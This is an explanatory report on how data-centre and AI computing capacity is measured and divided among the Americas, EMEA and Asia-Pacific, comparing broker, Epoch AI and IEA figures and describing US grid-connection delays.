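# Data-centre power by world region: how AI computing capacity is growing and whether the regional gaps persist

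## What live data-centre capacity means and how it is counted

A data centre is a building or group of buildings that houses computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Companies train and run artificial-intelligence (AI) models mainly in data centres, so how much AI computing a region can host depends on how many of these sites have opened there and how much electricity they can deliver to chips. The industry divides the world into the Americas; Europe, the Middle East and Africa (EMEA); and Asia-Pacific (APAC). Until 2023 the three regions split new capacity in fairly steady proportions, but since then most of it has gone to the United States. This change is hard to measure. Published figures for the world's data-centre capacity in a single year differ by tens of gigawatts, and figures for the part that serves AI differ almost fourfold, in large part because sources define capacity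 differently.

### Power and energy at a single site

The industry sizes a data centre by its electrical power, usually in megawatts (MW, a million watts) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). Live capacity is the power that finished and operating data centres can supply to computing equipment. A 1 GW site draws enough electricity for around a million US homes, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a site drawing 1 GW for 1,000 hours uses one terawatt-hour (TWh), the unit in which energy agencies report a year's consumption.

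Computers use only part of the electricity that enters a site. IT power is the power available to servers, storage and networking, while facility power covers the whole site, including cooling and electrical losses. According to the International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI*, servers account for about 60% of electricity demand in modern data centres. Cooling's share ranges from about 7% at an efficient site run by a hyperscaler (a company with very large cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Meta) to over 30% at a less efficient site that a firm runs for itself.

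Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is facility power divided by IT power, so a site with no overhead would have a PUE of 1.0. *Data Centre Atlas* (2026), by the property consultancy Knight Frank, puts the annual average at about 1.17 for leading hyperscalers and 1.39 for colocation companies, which rent out data-centre space. Those averages are based on energy used over a year, whereas capacity calculations need the ratio at full load. Epoch AI's *Methodology* calls this peak PUE and sets it by default at 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for everyone else. Peak PUE is slightly higher than the annual average because hot days require more cooling.

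Take a site with 100 MW of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.3. Average consumption at large AI sites is typically 60–80% of capacity, by Epoch AI's estimate, because of idle time and maintenance. The sums are then:

- Facility power: 100 MW × 1.3 = 130 MW.
- Average draw: 60% to 80% of 130 MW = 78 to 104 MW.
- Yearly energy: 78 to 104 MW × 8,760 hours = 0.68 to 0.91 TWh.

At full load all year, the site would use 1.14 TWh. The same data centre could correctly appear as 100 MW in a broker's table, 130 MW in a permit and around 90 MW on the utility's meter. A new site may draw much less, because operators fill their halls with servers gradually and often start with a larger grid connection than they need, as the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* explains.

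### From early stage to live

DC Byte, a firm that sells data on the data-centre market, sorts capacity into four stages, defined in *Data Centres Are Now the World's Most Competitive Infrastructure* (Blazheska, 2025). Capacity is at the early stage until the developer has secured land, power, permits and, in some cases, an anchor tenant (a large customer who signs up before the building opens). It is then committed. It counts as under construction during the mechanical, electrical and plumbing fit-out, which turns an empty shell into a data centre. It becomes live when the fit-out is complete and the site is operating. The first three stages make up the pipeline.

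Read literally, DC Byte's definitions count a site where builders are still pouring concrete as "committed", so its "under construction" category is narrower than the everyday phrase. A live hall may also be half empty, because the definition of "live" covers the building's own equipment but not the tenant's chips.

A single campus can have buildings at several stages of completion. On 24 March 2026 Epoch AI recorded two working buildings at Stargate Abilene, a Texas site where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, with a combined 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of facility power. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete but were not fully operational, building 5 still had light construction activity, and building 6 had no chillers. A single figure for Abilene in March could therefore have meant IT power or facility power, and could have covered only the working buildings or the unfinished ones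 too. The campus has since reached 824 MW of IT power.

Adding the stages together produces very large totals. Blazheska gives Georgia and Pennsylvania a combined "total capacity" of more than 27.5 GW. Knight Frank's *Data Centres Global Forecast Report* (2026) counts only live IT capacity: 33 GW for the whole of the Americas in 2025, and 1.4 GW for Atlanta, Georgia's main market. Most of the 27.5 GW must therefore still be in the pipeline. Some of it may never open. Blazheska complains that too many operators announce capacity they cannot deliver. By DC Byte's count, committed supply has grown more than sixfold since 2019, while power delays have slowed construction in mature markets.

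### Regions and H100-equivalents

Knight Frank adds up smaller regional totals to get figures for three broad regions: the Americas (North and South America), EMEA (Europe, the Middle East and Africa) and APAC (Asia and Oceania). According to the *2026 Global Data Center Market Outlook* by JLL, another large property firm, the United States holds about 90% of capacity in the Americas, so a figure for the Americas mostly reflects the United States. APAC combines China with Japan, India, Australia and Southeast Asia. The IEA reports the United States, China and Europe separately, which is often more useful but makes its figures hard to compare with the brokers'.

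Megawatts measure electricity, and chips differ in how much computing they do with it. To compare computing capacity, analysts convert chips into H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's (about 1.98 × 10¹⁵), then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The performance figures come from data sheets, and real performance can differ from them.

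The choice of unit can change how sites rank and how large a country's share appears. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana has more IT power than Abilene (1,037 MW against 824 MW) but less computing capacity (about 0.8 million H100-equivalents against 1.0 million). Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts China's share of world AI computing at 11.5% in gigawatts and around 5% in H100-equivalents.

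### Four ways of counting

Brokers and market-data firms survey buildings. DC Byte tracks 8,000 facilities and, according to Blazheska, checks them through more than 29,000 quarterly site validations and more than 2,400 in-person inspections. Such surveys cover every region and every stage of development, so they are the natural source for regional comparisons. However, surveyors can establish that a hall has 20 MW of working power supply far more easily than they can find out what hardware the tenant has installed or how hard it runs. Firms surveying the property market also have little reason to cover server rooms inside other buildings, such as a bank's basement.

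Epoch AI estimates a site's power capacity from its cooling equipment. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so a large AI site usually needs cooling equipment big enough to see from outside. The analysts find sites through news reports, permits or satellite images, then identify the type of cooling unit and count the units and their fans. They estimate how much heat each unit can remove using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. They multiply this by the number of units and divide by an allowance for heat from other equipment to get IT power, then multiply by peak PUE to get facility power. At one building of Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, they estimated 210.5 MW of cooling from seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. The water flow in a permit document implied almost exactly the same figure.

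Epoch AI estimates that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, analysts first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Incomplete coverage is a larger problem. Epoch AI can miss sites under 100 MW, standard Amazon buildings (which have no obvious fans outside), and plans in places where local governments don't publish permits. On 3 December 2026, it put its coverage at 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the listed sites are in the United States, and Epoch AI accepts smaller sites in other countries than it does there, so the list is a poor guide to regional shares.

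Analysts can also count chips instead of buildings. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains how Epoch AI does this for the five largest makers, few of which disclose their volumes. For Nvidia and AMD, the analysts divide revenue by average prices. For Google, they work back from the revenue of its supplier, Broadcom. For Huawei, they combine outside estimates, which for 2025 ranged from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips. For Amazon, they start from about 1.3 million chips at two campuses and assume these are about half of the total.

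A chip count includes hardware in buildings that nobody has found, but it also includes chips still waiting to be installed. It does not subtract retired chips, and it leaves out smaller makers. In most of Epoch AI's intervals, the upper bound is roughly twice the lower. The chip count and the satellite work are not fully independent, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if they were. The Amazon figure rests partly on satellite analysis, and the 46% coverage estimate uses the chip total as its denominator.

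The IEA models data centres' electricity use, and its key input is the industry's near-term projections for server shipments. The datafile for its *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) gives installed capacity, PUE, load factor (average draw as a share of the maximum) and consumption by region. The IEA's modelled totals for the world's data centres, including companies' own as well as commercial ones, are 415 TWh for 2024 and 485 TWh for 2025. But the IEA acknowledges substantial uncertainty even about present consumption, and a region with a few busy sites can have the same yearly energy total as one with many idle ones.

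### Why the world totals differ

Knight Frank's forecast report gives 59,962 MW of live IT capacity worldwide in 2025. Knight Frank's *Data Centres* (2026) gives 62 GW for the same year, which suggests the first figure is less precise than its digits imply. JLL's total is far larger. JLL expects capacity to grow by 97 GW between 2025 and 2030 and reach 200 GW, which implies about 103 GW in 2025.

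The two firms' totals differ at least partly because they count different types of facility. Knight Frank counts colocation, self-build (sites that companies build for their own use) and build-to-suit (sites that a developer builds for one tenant). JLL also counts on-premises facilities, the server rooms that organisations run for themselves. It is uncertain how much of the 43 GW gap these facilities explain. The firms' figures differ proportionally more for APAC (32 GW from JLL and 14.5 GW from Knight Frank) than for the world as a whole, so a region's share of capacity depends on which firm's figures are used.

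The IEA's figure of 485 TWh a year, an average draw of 55 GW, provides a rough check on the two capacity totals. With a PUE of 1.3, Knight Frank's 60 GW of IT power would need 78 GW at full load, so the IEA's average is 71% of that. JLL's 103 GW, if it also refers to IT power, would need about 134 GW, which lowers the ratio to 41%. The comparison with JLL is closer to like for like because the IEA includes companies' own data centres, but 41% is plausible only if those sites run well below their limits. The check cannot settle which total is right, but it shows that a 43 GW gap in capacity need not mean a large disagreement about electricity use.

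Knight Frank's scope is better suited to tracking where new AI capacity goes, because the largest AI projects are self-built, leased or built to suit, and JLL expects on-premises capacity in APAC to shrink as firms move to the cloud.

### How much of the capacity is for AI

Knight Frank counts about 8 GW of AI capacity in 2025, or 12.9% of its 62 GW total. The AI figure covers sites companies build for AI themselves and space they lease for AI from colocation operators. In January 2026, Epoch AI published a figure of about 30 GW for the end of 2025, and Europe 2031 uses the same number for AI data-centre capacity at the start of 2026.

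Epoch AI calculates its 30 GW by multiplying the number of chips of each type sold by their rated power, the most a chip can draw continuously, and then multiplying the total by 2.5 to cover the other equipment and losses. It derives that multiplier mainly from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 systems. The rest of the server raises power by a factor of 1.53, switches and other IT equipment by 1.14, and cooling and electrical losses by 1.4, which together make 2.44. The 30 GW is therefore facility power, assuming every chip is installed and running at its rated power. Knight Frank's 8 GW is IT power, which excludes cooling and electrical losses. Dividing Epoch AI's 30 GW by 1.4 converts it to about 21 GW of IT power.

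| Estimate | Date | What it counts | Kind of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Frank: 8 GW | 2025 | Capacity built or leased for AI | IT |
| Epoch AI: 30 GW | End of 2025 | Chips from five makers, all at full load | Facility |
| Epoch AI, converted: about 21 GW | End of 2025 | The same chips, without cooling and losses | IT |
| JLL: about 26 GW | 2025 | A quarter of workloads, applied to 103 GW | Unclear |
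| Epoch AI: 15.7 GW | Late 2026 | 99 identified sites | IT |

The conversion removes 9 GW of the 22 GW gap, and the delay in installing chips removes some more. Epoch AI assumes that a chip goes into service about one quarter after it is sold. The IEA's satellite tracking shows the capacity of specialised AI sites more than tripling in 18 months, or growing about 20% a quarter. Taking one quarter's growth off the converted estimate of 21 GW leaves 17 or 18 GW. If Epoch AI has also overestimated chip sales by a factor of 1.5, roughly the edge of its usual interval, around 12 GW would still be running, about 50% more than Knight Frank counts.

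The most likely explanation for the rest is how capacity is classified. Cloud companies put AI chips into buildings that also serve, or once served, ordinary cloud customers. Epoch AI notes that a standard Amazon building with no visible special cooling can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. A broker who sorts capacity by the purpose of the building or the lease would probably count that capacity as cloud. JLL's estimate that AI made up about a quarter of workloads in 2025 also suggests that AI capacity is larger than 8 GW, though a share of workloads is not necessarily a share of power.

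The 8 GW figure is too low as a measure of all the AI computing in the world, but it is a reasonable measure of the market for dedicated AI buildings and leases. The chip-based figure of 30 GW is suited to estimating how much computing exists and how much power it could demand at once. It overstates consumption unless it is adjusted for utilisation. If every chip is installed and utilisation is 60–80%, the average draw is 18 to 24 GW, or roughly 160 to 210 TWh a year. Sales totals do not record where buyers install the chips, so comparing live capacity across regions still requires surveys of buildings.

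## Live capacity in the Americas, EMEA and Asia-Pacific since 2019

DC Byte's *2025 Global Data Centre Index*, the main record of how the three regions have divided new capacity, covers more than 7,500 data centres and uses data collected in February 2025. The world's live capacity grew by 26 GW between 2019 and 2024, and operators opened about 2.2 times as much new capacity in 2024 as in 2019. Knight Frank gives a similar rise in live supply, from 25.7 GW in 2020 to 50.3 GW in 2024. According to DC Byte, about 50% of new capacity before 2023 opened in the Americas, 25% in EMEA and 25% in APAC. The Americas' share rose from 50% in 2023 to 62% in 2024.

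DC Byte's 62% probably refers to the Americas rather than the United States, since all the percentages would then cover the same place. The wording is unclear because the sentence names the United States but then calls it "the region", and the next sentence gives the Americas' earlier share of 50%. *Historic data center demand amid dwindling supply*, a trade-press summary from w.media, attributes the 62% to the United States, but it is weak evidence because it also lists Alberta and Bogotá among "alternative US markets".

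The main finding holds either way. The United States has 87% of the capacity that DC Byte tracks in the Americas. If it also took 87% of the region's new capacity, there are two possibilities:

- If 62% is the Americas' share, the United States received about 54% of the world's additions.
- If 62% is the United States' share, the Americas as a whole received about 71%.

The Americas received at least 62% of new capacity in 2024, and the United States probably received more than half. It is less clear when the regional split changed. If the figures refer to the Americas, the split held through 2023 and changed in 2024. If they refer to the United States, its share was already rising in 2023, from about 44% earlier.

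A single year is also weak evidence. If yearly additions grew smoothly, DC Byte's figures imply that operators opened roughly 7 GW in 2024. Twelve percentage points of that is about 0.8 GW, the IT power that Stargate Abilene alone has today. A few large campuses opening some months earlier or later could therefore have shifted the split by that much. In 2024, dedicated AI buildings made up only 11% of take-up (capacity that customers leased or built for themselves), while public cloud made up 52% of the take-up that DC Byte could classify, though cloud buildings can also hold AI chips.

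### Live totals by region

DC Byte's *2026 Global Data Centre Index Report* (2026) mainly ranks individual markets, so regional totals after 2024 come mostly from property firms. Of these, Knight Frank publishes all three regions together, while Cushman & Wakefield spreads its figures over several publications. Polifke (2026), in *Global Data Center Market Comparison*, gives 43.4 GW for the Americas and 11.4 GW for EMEA at the end of 2025, and Cushman & Wakefield's *APAC Data Centre Update* gives 13.8 GW for APAC. These figures appear to come from one dataset, because the matching amounts under construction (25.3, 2.7 and 3.7 GW) add up to the world total of 31.7 GW in the firm's global comparison.

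In mid-2026, live capacity was 50.3 GW in the Americas (Cushman & Wakefield, *Americas Data Center Update*, 2026) and just over 12.1 GW in EMEA (Cushman & Wakefield, 2026). APAC added about 1.4 GW in the first half of the year, bringing its total to about 15.2 GW (Foo, *Asia Pacific's Data Centre Development Pipeline Reaches Record 26.5GW in H1 2026*, 2026).

JLL puts capacity at 32 GW in Asia-Pacific and about half of the world total in the Americas. It forecasts that EMEA will add 13 GW by 2030 while growing 10% a year. Five years of growth at that rate adds 61%, which implies a starting capacity of about 21 GW.

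| Count | Americas | EMEA | APAC | Americas ÷ EMEA | Americas ÷ APAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Frank, 2025 | 33.1 GW (55%) | 12.4 GW (21%) | 14.5 GW (24%) | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Cushman & Wakefield, end of 2025 | 43.4 GW (63%) | 11.4 GW (17%) | 13.8 GW (20%) | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Cushman & Wakefield, mid-2026 | 50.3 GW (65%) | 12.1 GW (16%) | 15.2 GW (20%) | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| JLL, 2025 | about 50 GW (49%) | about 21 GW (20%) | 32 GW (31%) | 2.4 | 1.6 |

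All the counts rank the Americas first in live capacity, APAC second and EMEA third. The Americas have at least 2.4 times as much as EMEA and at least 1.6 times as much as APAC. It is less clear whether they have more than EMEA and APAC combined. They do by a wide margin in Cushman & Wakefield's count and by 6 GW in Knight Frank's, but JLL's count, which includes on-premises server rooms, gives them about half of the total.

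Knight Frank puts live capacity outside the Americas at 26.9 GW in 2025, and Cushman & Wakefield puts it at 25.2 GW. Some of their city figures are closer. Foo reports that Johor, in Malaysia, had 1,110 MW in mid-2026 after growing 24% in six months, which implies about 895 MW at the end of 2025. Knight Frank's figure is 872 MW. For Sydney, the same calculation gives 784 MW, against Knight Frank's 779 MW. The gap is wider for Mumbai, at about 767 MW against 586 MW.

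Cushman & Wakefield and Knight Frank differ most on the Americas, where Cushman & Wakefield counts 10 GW more. One plausible cause is that hyperscalers build many of their own sites there, and a firm that tracks leases and property sales can miss some of them. If so, Knight Frank's figure for the Americas is less complete, and the true gap between the regions is closer to Cushman & Wakefield's ratios.

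### Additions since 2024

According to Cushman & Wakefield's totals, the Americas gained 6.9 GW of capacity in the first half of 2026, while APAC gained 1.4 GW and EMEA 0.7 GW. The Americas' share of additions was about 77%, well above DC Byte's 62% for 2024.

This split is uncertain because a total also rises when a firm finds sites that were already running. Such revisions can be large, as the EMEA series shows. Cushman & Wakefield originally put the region at 9.3 GW in mid-2024. A year later the total was 10.3 GW, and the growth rate in Poland Insight's *EMEA Data Centre Capacity Grows 21% Year-on-Year* implies a mid-2024 total of only 8.5 GW. The mid-2026 total was 12.1 GW, which the firm describes as a rise of more than 36% in two years, implying about 8.9 GW in mid-2024. The three mid-2024 values span 0.8 GW, which is more than EMEA gained in the first half of 2026.

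Only a much bigger revision to the figures for the Americas would change the conclusion. Even if half of the 6.9 GW had been running before 2026, the region's share of additions would still be 62%.

Data on hyperscalers' own fleets show the same trend over a longer period. In the early 2020s, when these companies had 700 large data centres, the United States held 49% of the capacity, and its share was falling by about a percentage point a year, according to figures from the market-research firm Synergy Research Group published by The Tech Capital. The US share then rose, reaching 54% at the end of 2024, according to Synergy's *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136; Average Size Increases*. By the time the count reached 1,297, the share was 55%, up from 52% three years earlier, according to Synergy's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity*.

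A country's share of all existing capacity moves much less than its share of additions, and the US share of existing capacity rose by three points in three years. Synergy found that hyperscale capacity had doubled in just under four years, which is growth of about 68% in three. If the world started with 100 MW, 52 MW of it in the United States, it would have 168 MW three years later, and the US share of 55% would be 92 MW. The United States would have gained 40 of the 68 MW added, or about 59%.

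Live capacity has kept growing in the other regions. EMEA's rose 19%, or about 1.8 GW, in 2025, according to Cushman & Wakefield. Phua (2026) reports in *Dallas, Texas Ranked No. 1 Primary Data Market in the World* that APAC added more than 1.5 GW that year, an increase of about 12%. APAC then added nearly as much again in the first half of 2026.

CBRE's *Global Data Center Trends 2026* compares the leased data-centre market in each region's four largest cities. In the year to the first quarter of 2026, inventory grew by 33% in North America, 18.9% in Europe and 13.4% in Asia-Pacific. A year earlier, growth had been 43% in North America and 7.2% in Europe.

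Latin America grew fastest in CBRE's comparison, at 41.3%, but from a small base. Its four largest markets gained about 305 MW combined, most of it in the Mexican city of Querétaro, while Northern Virginia alone gained 1,136 MW. A region can therefore grow faster than the United States for a year and still fall further behind it in gigawatts.

### The United States and the largest markets

Most of the Americas' capacity is in the United States: 87% by DC Byte's count and about 90% by JLL's. Applying those percentages to the regional totals gives the following ranges for 2025:

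- Knight Frank: 29 to 30 GW in the United States, or 48–50% of the world total.
- Cushman & Wakefield: 38 to 39 GW, or 55–57%.
- JLL: 43 to 45 GW, or 42–44%.

The *Global Data Center Report (2026)* from the International Data Center Authority (IDCA), an industry body, puts the United States at 43% of the world's data-centre electricity consumption, near the bottom of the combined range. Some of its national figures look doubtful. It gives Germany 5.5 GW, half of Knight Frank's total for all of Europe, although Knight Frank counts only 0.9 GW in Frankfurt, the country's largest hub.

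Knight Frank counted 10.8 GW of live capacity in Europe in 2025, 87% of the EMEA total. The Middle East had 1.2 GW, and Africa had 0.4 GW, which was less than 1% of the world total. South America had 0.9 GW, so almost all of the Americas' capacity was in North America.

China's part of the APAC total is harder to establish. Knight Frank lists 13 APAC cities with a combined 7.1 GW, none of them in mainland China, which leaves at most 7.5 GW for the mainland. IDCA estimates that Chinese data centres draw 8.5 GW on average. With a PUE of 1.3, 7.5 GW of IT power would be 9.8 GW of facility power, so both figures could be true only if Chinese sites ran close to their limits and the rest of APAC outside the listed cities had almost no capacity. More probably, IDCA includes facilities that Knight Frank leaves out, or overestimates consumption. If Knight Frank does leave out many Chinese facilities,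 APAC's true share is higher than 24%, as JLL's broader count suggests.

Northern Virginia, around the town of Ashburn, is the largest data-centre market in the world. Its size depends on where each firm draws the boundary and which buildings it includes:

| Source and date | Area | Live capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Cushman & Wakefield, end of 2025 | Virginia | 11.3 GW |
| JLL, mid-2026 | Northern Virginia | nearly 7 GW |
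| DC Byte, early 2026 | Ashburn | 5.6 GW |
| Knight Frank, 2025 | Ashburn | 5.4 GW |
| CBRE, early 2026 | Northern Virginia, wholesale leased space only | 4.2 GW |

The Cushman & Wakefield figure comes from Durban's *Dallas, Texas Ranked No. 1 Primary Data Market in the World* (2026), the JLL figure from its *Data center demand exceeds expectations*, and the DC Byte figure from w.media's *Land, power, and pushback constrain top data center markets in the Americas* (2026). By Cushman & Wakefield's count, Virginia has almost exactly as much live capacity as all of EMEA. Knight Frank uses a narrower boundary, but its figure for Ashburn is still higher than the combined 4.8 GW for London, Dublin, Frankfurt, Paris and Amsterdam.

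No other American city comes close to Ashburn's capacity. In Knight Frank's data, Phoenix has 1.8 GW, Columbus 1.6 GW, Dallas 1.5 GW and Atlanta 1.4 GW. London has about the same capacity as Atlanta, while Dublin (1.3 GW) and Tokyo (1.2 GW) have a little less. The nine US cities that Knight Frank lists have a combined 14.5 GW, about half of the national total, so much of the American lead lies outside the big cities. Beijing is the largest APAC market, with 2.4 GW by DC Byte's count, and the only one above 2 GW, according to Phua.

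Hyperscalers' data centres follow a similar pattern. Twenty markets hold 60% of their capacity, according to Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* (2026). Fifteen are in the United States, four are in Asia-Pacific, and only Dublin is in Europe. Northern Virginia and Greater Beijing together hold 17% of the world total, and the next three markets are Oregon, Iowa and Ohio. Synergy counts some whole US states as single markets, which makes it easier for those states to reach the top twenty.

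### Where AI computing is located

AI computing is more geographically concentrated than data-centre capacity in general. In May 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance. (A GPU cluster is a large group of graphics processing units, the chips companies use most for AI, working together.) China was second with 15%, leaving roughly 10% for all other countries combined. Germany, Japan and France, long leaders in scientific supercomputing, had only small shares.

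The United States' share of GPU performance (three-quarters) is not directly comparable with its share of live capacity (about half), because chips differ in how much computing they do per megawatt. Epoch AI's estimate is also old for such a fast-growing industry. If specialised AI sites have kept growing at the pace the IEA observed, most of the AI capacity running in December 2026 opened after the estimate was made.

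Epoch AI's newer database of individual sites confirms that the largest campuses are American. In late 2026 Epoch AI listed 99 AI data centres with 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. The five largest are all in the United States:

| Site | Owner of the chips or site | IT power | Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1.48 million |
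| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 0.82 million |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1.02 million |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 0.77 million |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 0.77 million |

Colossus 2 has about as much IT power as Knight Frank counted in all of Tokyo's data centres in 2025. The five sites together have 4.4 GW, or 28% of the power in the database. Texas has 15 of the 99 sites, Ohio and Virginia seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa four each. The sites outside the United States include two in Johor, Malaysia, both belonging to the operator DayOne.

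Because the database is incomplete and its coverage uneven, these counts do not give a reliable national share. They do provide a minimum for the largest American sites. If unlisted sites use as much power for a given amount of computing as listed ones, Epoch AI's coverage estimate of 46% implies about 34 GW of AI capacity worldwide. The five largest campuses would then hold about 13% of it, or between 8% and 22% across Epoch AI's coverage range of 30% to 79%. Even 8% is a large share for five sites, but it is weak evidence about the other 94 or about the capacity that Epoch AI has not found. The May 2025 estimate therefore remains the better guide to national shares, though it needs a wide margin of error to allow for capacity opened since.

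### Electricity use in 2025

Electricity consumption offers a further check on the building counts. The IEA gives the growth of total electricity demand by region, which includes homes, factories and everything else:

| Region | Growth in total electricity demand, 2025 | Growth in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| World | about 3% | 4.4% |
| China | 5.1% | 7.0% |
| Middle East | nearly 4% | slightly lower than in 2025 |
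| Southeast Asia | about 3% | 8.6% |
| United States | 2% | 2.8% |
| India | 1.4% | over 6% |
| European Union | 1% | 1.6% |

This ranking has little to do with where companies put data centres. China accounted for 58% of the world's growth in electricity demand, mainly because much of its economy, including buildings, transport and industry, uses more power each year. India's demand growth fell sharply because an early and intense monsoon reduced the need for air conditioning and water pumping. Data centres worldwide used 70 TWh more than in 2024, an increase of about 17%, while total demand rose by around 800 TWh. The increase in China's total consumption was more than six times the increase from all the world's data centres.

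The IEA attributes around half of the growth in US electricity demand to data centres. In the European Union, it lists them as one of several contributors to demand growth, along with a colder winter, summer heatwaves, electric vehicles and heat pumps.

A rough estimate puts the US share of global growth in data-centre electricity use at 60%. IDCA's figures imply that the country uses about 4,300 TWh of electricity a year, so growth of 2% is about 85 TWh. Data centres account for half of that, or about 43 TWh of the 70 TWh they added worldwide. Because the IEA rounds its growth rate to a whole percentage point, the true share could be between about 45% and 75%. The central estimate is close to the 59% derived from Synergy's hyperscale data and to the 54–62% that DC Byte's figures imply for 2024.

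## How a data centre gets its electricity, and where the delays arise

Builders can finish a data centre in one to two years, but in many places a new grid connection can take five to ten, according to the IEA. The local wires that serve homes and shops can't carry enough power for a large site, so it usually connects to the transmission system, the high-voltage network that carries electricity over long distances. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates most of that network. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) suggests defining a "large load" as a new commercial or industrial customer with a peak demand of at least 50 MW at a single site, connected at more than 69 kilovolts. The biggest AI campuses need more than 500 MW.

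### From application to first power

The developer first sends the local utility a load request, giving the site's location, how much power it needs and how quickly its demand will grow. Where a regional grid operator runs the transmission system, the utility normally asks the operator for service on the site's behalf. Vague rules can slow this stage. PJM Interconnection runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from Illinois to New Jersey, including Virginia. In June 2026 FERC found that PJM's tariff (its rulebook of prices and conditions) appeared to be unjust or unreasonable, partly because it lacked provisions on how large loads apply and how PJM studies them. Requests also change quickly. Commonwealth Edison, the Chicago utility, told PJM to expect 11 GW of extra demand by 2040, 6 GW more than in its submission a year earlier.

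Engineers then study what the site would do to the grid. They add it to a computer model of the network under high demand, then remove one line or transformer at a time. If another piece of equipment would overload, they work out which upgrades would prevent it. When a project ahead in the queue withdraws or changes size, they may have to repeat the work.

AI sites are harder to model than older ones because their demand can change so quickly. In one documented case, demand from a block of AI-training servers rose from 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. FERC is concerned that unclear study rules for such loads could lead to delays and to disputes over timelines and upgrades, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center Large Load Interconnections* (2026). *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports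 that PJM has proposed a single one-year review covering large loads and new power plants together.

Once the study has identified the upgrades, the parties have to agree on who pays for them. If the utility spreads the cost over all its customers, households may end up paying for a site that never opens. If it charges the first developer for everything, later arrivals use the upgrades without paying, so each developer has a reason to wait for another to go first. FERC wants PJM to adopt a standard cost recovery agreement, under which a large customer would commit to a minimum contribution to the transmission owner's costs. A minimum matters because data centres use less power than they reserve. The Electric Power Research Institute, a US research body, found that the hyperscale sites it examined drew on average 75% of their grid-connected capacity over a year, and smaller colocation sites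 57%. Negotiations over payment have no standard length and last until the parties sign.

Construction of the connection can then begin. Every large site needs a substation, where transformers step the voltage down and switchgear (circuit breakers and switches) isolates faults. If a nearby line has spare capacity, the site then needs only a short link to it. Otherwise, the utility may have to build a new line. That takes four to eight years in advanced economies, according to the IEA's 2025 report, because the builder needs land rights and permits along the whole route. Northern Virginia, part of the PJM grid region, has this problem. Two groups that promote grid technology told FERC that PJM could host as much as 70% of future US data-centre development, and that the concentration there was creating intense pressure for new lines.

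Transformers take an average of two to three years to arrive. A utility can save time by ordering them before the study is complete, but it risks paying for equipment that a cancelled project no longer needs.

The last step is energisation, when the utility tests the protective equipment and switches the connection on. The building must also be ready. Epoch AI assumes that a data centre begins operating 150 days after its roof is finished, which allows time to fit out the interior and install the racks and network.

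Several of these steps can overlap, but the slowest one determines when a site gets power. Suppose the study takes one year, as PJM has proposed, and the utility orders equipment only afterwards. A site beside a line with spare capacity would have to wait for its transformers and would get power in three to four years, while a site that needs a new line would wait five to nine years. In both cases, the developer could build the data centre during the wait.

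Published figures for time to power depend heavily on when the count starts. Epoch AI counts from the first visible land clearing or construction, which may come years after the developer asks the utility for power. Its figures therefore leave out much of the wait for a grid connection, and developers who choose sites with power already available will look especially fast.

### Average waits by region

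Cushman & Wakefield's comparison of 107 markets gives average connection times for large new consumers, as Polifke reports. They bear little relation to the capacity that the same firm found each region had added in the first half of 2026:

| Region | Average wait for a large connection | Live capacity added, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Americas | 5.0 years | 6.9 GW |
| EMEA | 5.2 years | 0.7 GW |
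| APAC | 2.7 years | 1.4 GW |
| World | 4.4 years | 9.0 GW |

In the press release that Phua also covers, Cushman & Wakefield describes the figures as "power delivery timelines for new large-load requests". They are therefore expected waits, from request to delivery of power, for sites applying now. The firm has not explained in its public summaries how it estimated the wait in each market or combined markets into averages.

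The firm probably counted every market equally, judging by its world figure. A plain average over 107 markets comes to 4.4 years if about 31 of them are in APAC, which is plausible because the firm's rankings name at least 26 APAC markets. Weighting the regions by live capacity would instead give about 4.6 years. If the firm did count markets equally, Hanoi affects the APAC average as much as Beijing does. Developers do not spread their projects equally across markets, so the wait at a typical new site could be well above or below its region's average.

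These waits do not explain why most new capacity goes to the Americas, where the average delay is almost the same as in EMEA and nearly twice that in APAC. Part of the reason is that a site that opened in 2026 may have applied for its connection in 2021 or 2022, when fewer projects were competing. American developers can also look among many local grids for the one that can connect them soonest, or generate their own electricity while they wait.

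### The queue for consumers and the queue for power plants

Grid operators keep separate queues for new power plants and new consumers. Wind, solar, gas and battery projects wait in the first for permission to supply electricity to the grid, and data centres wait in the second for permission to draw it. In older American reports, "the interconnection queue" usually refers to the one for power plants. The same engineers often study the requests in both queues, so a surge in one can slow the other.

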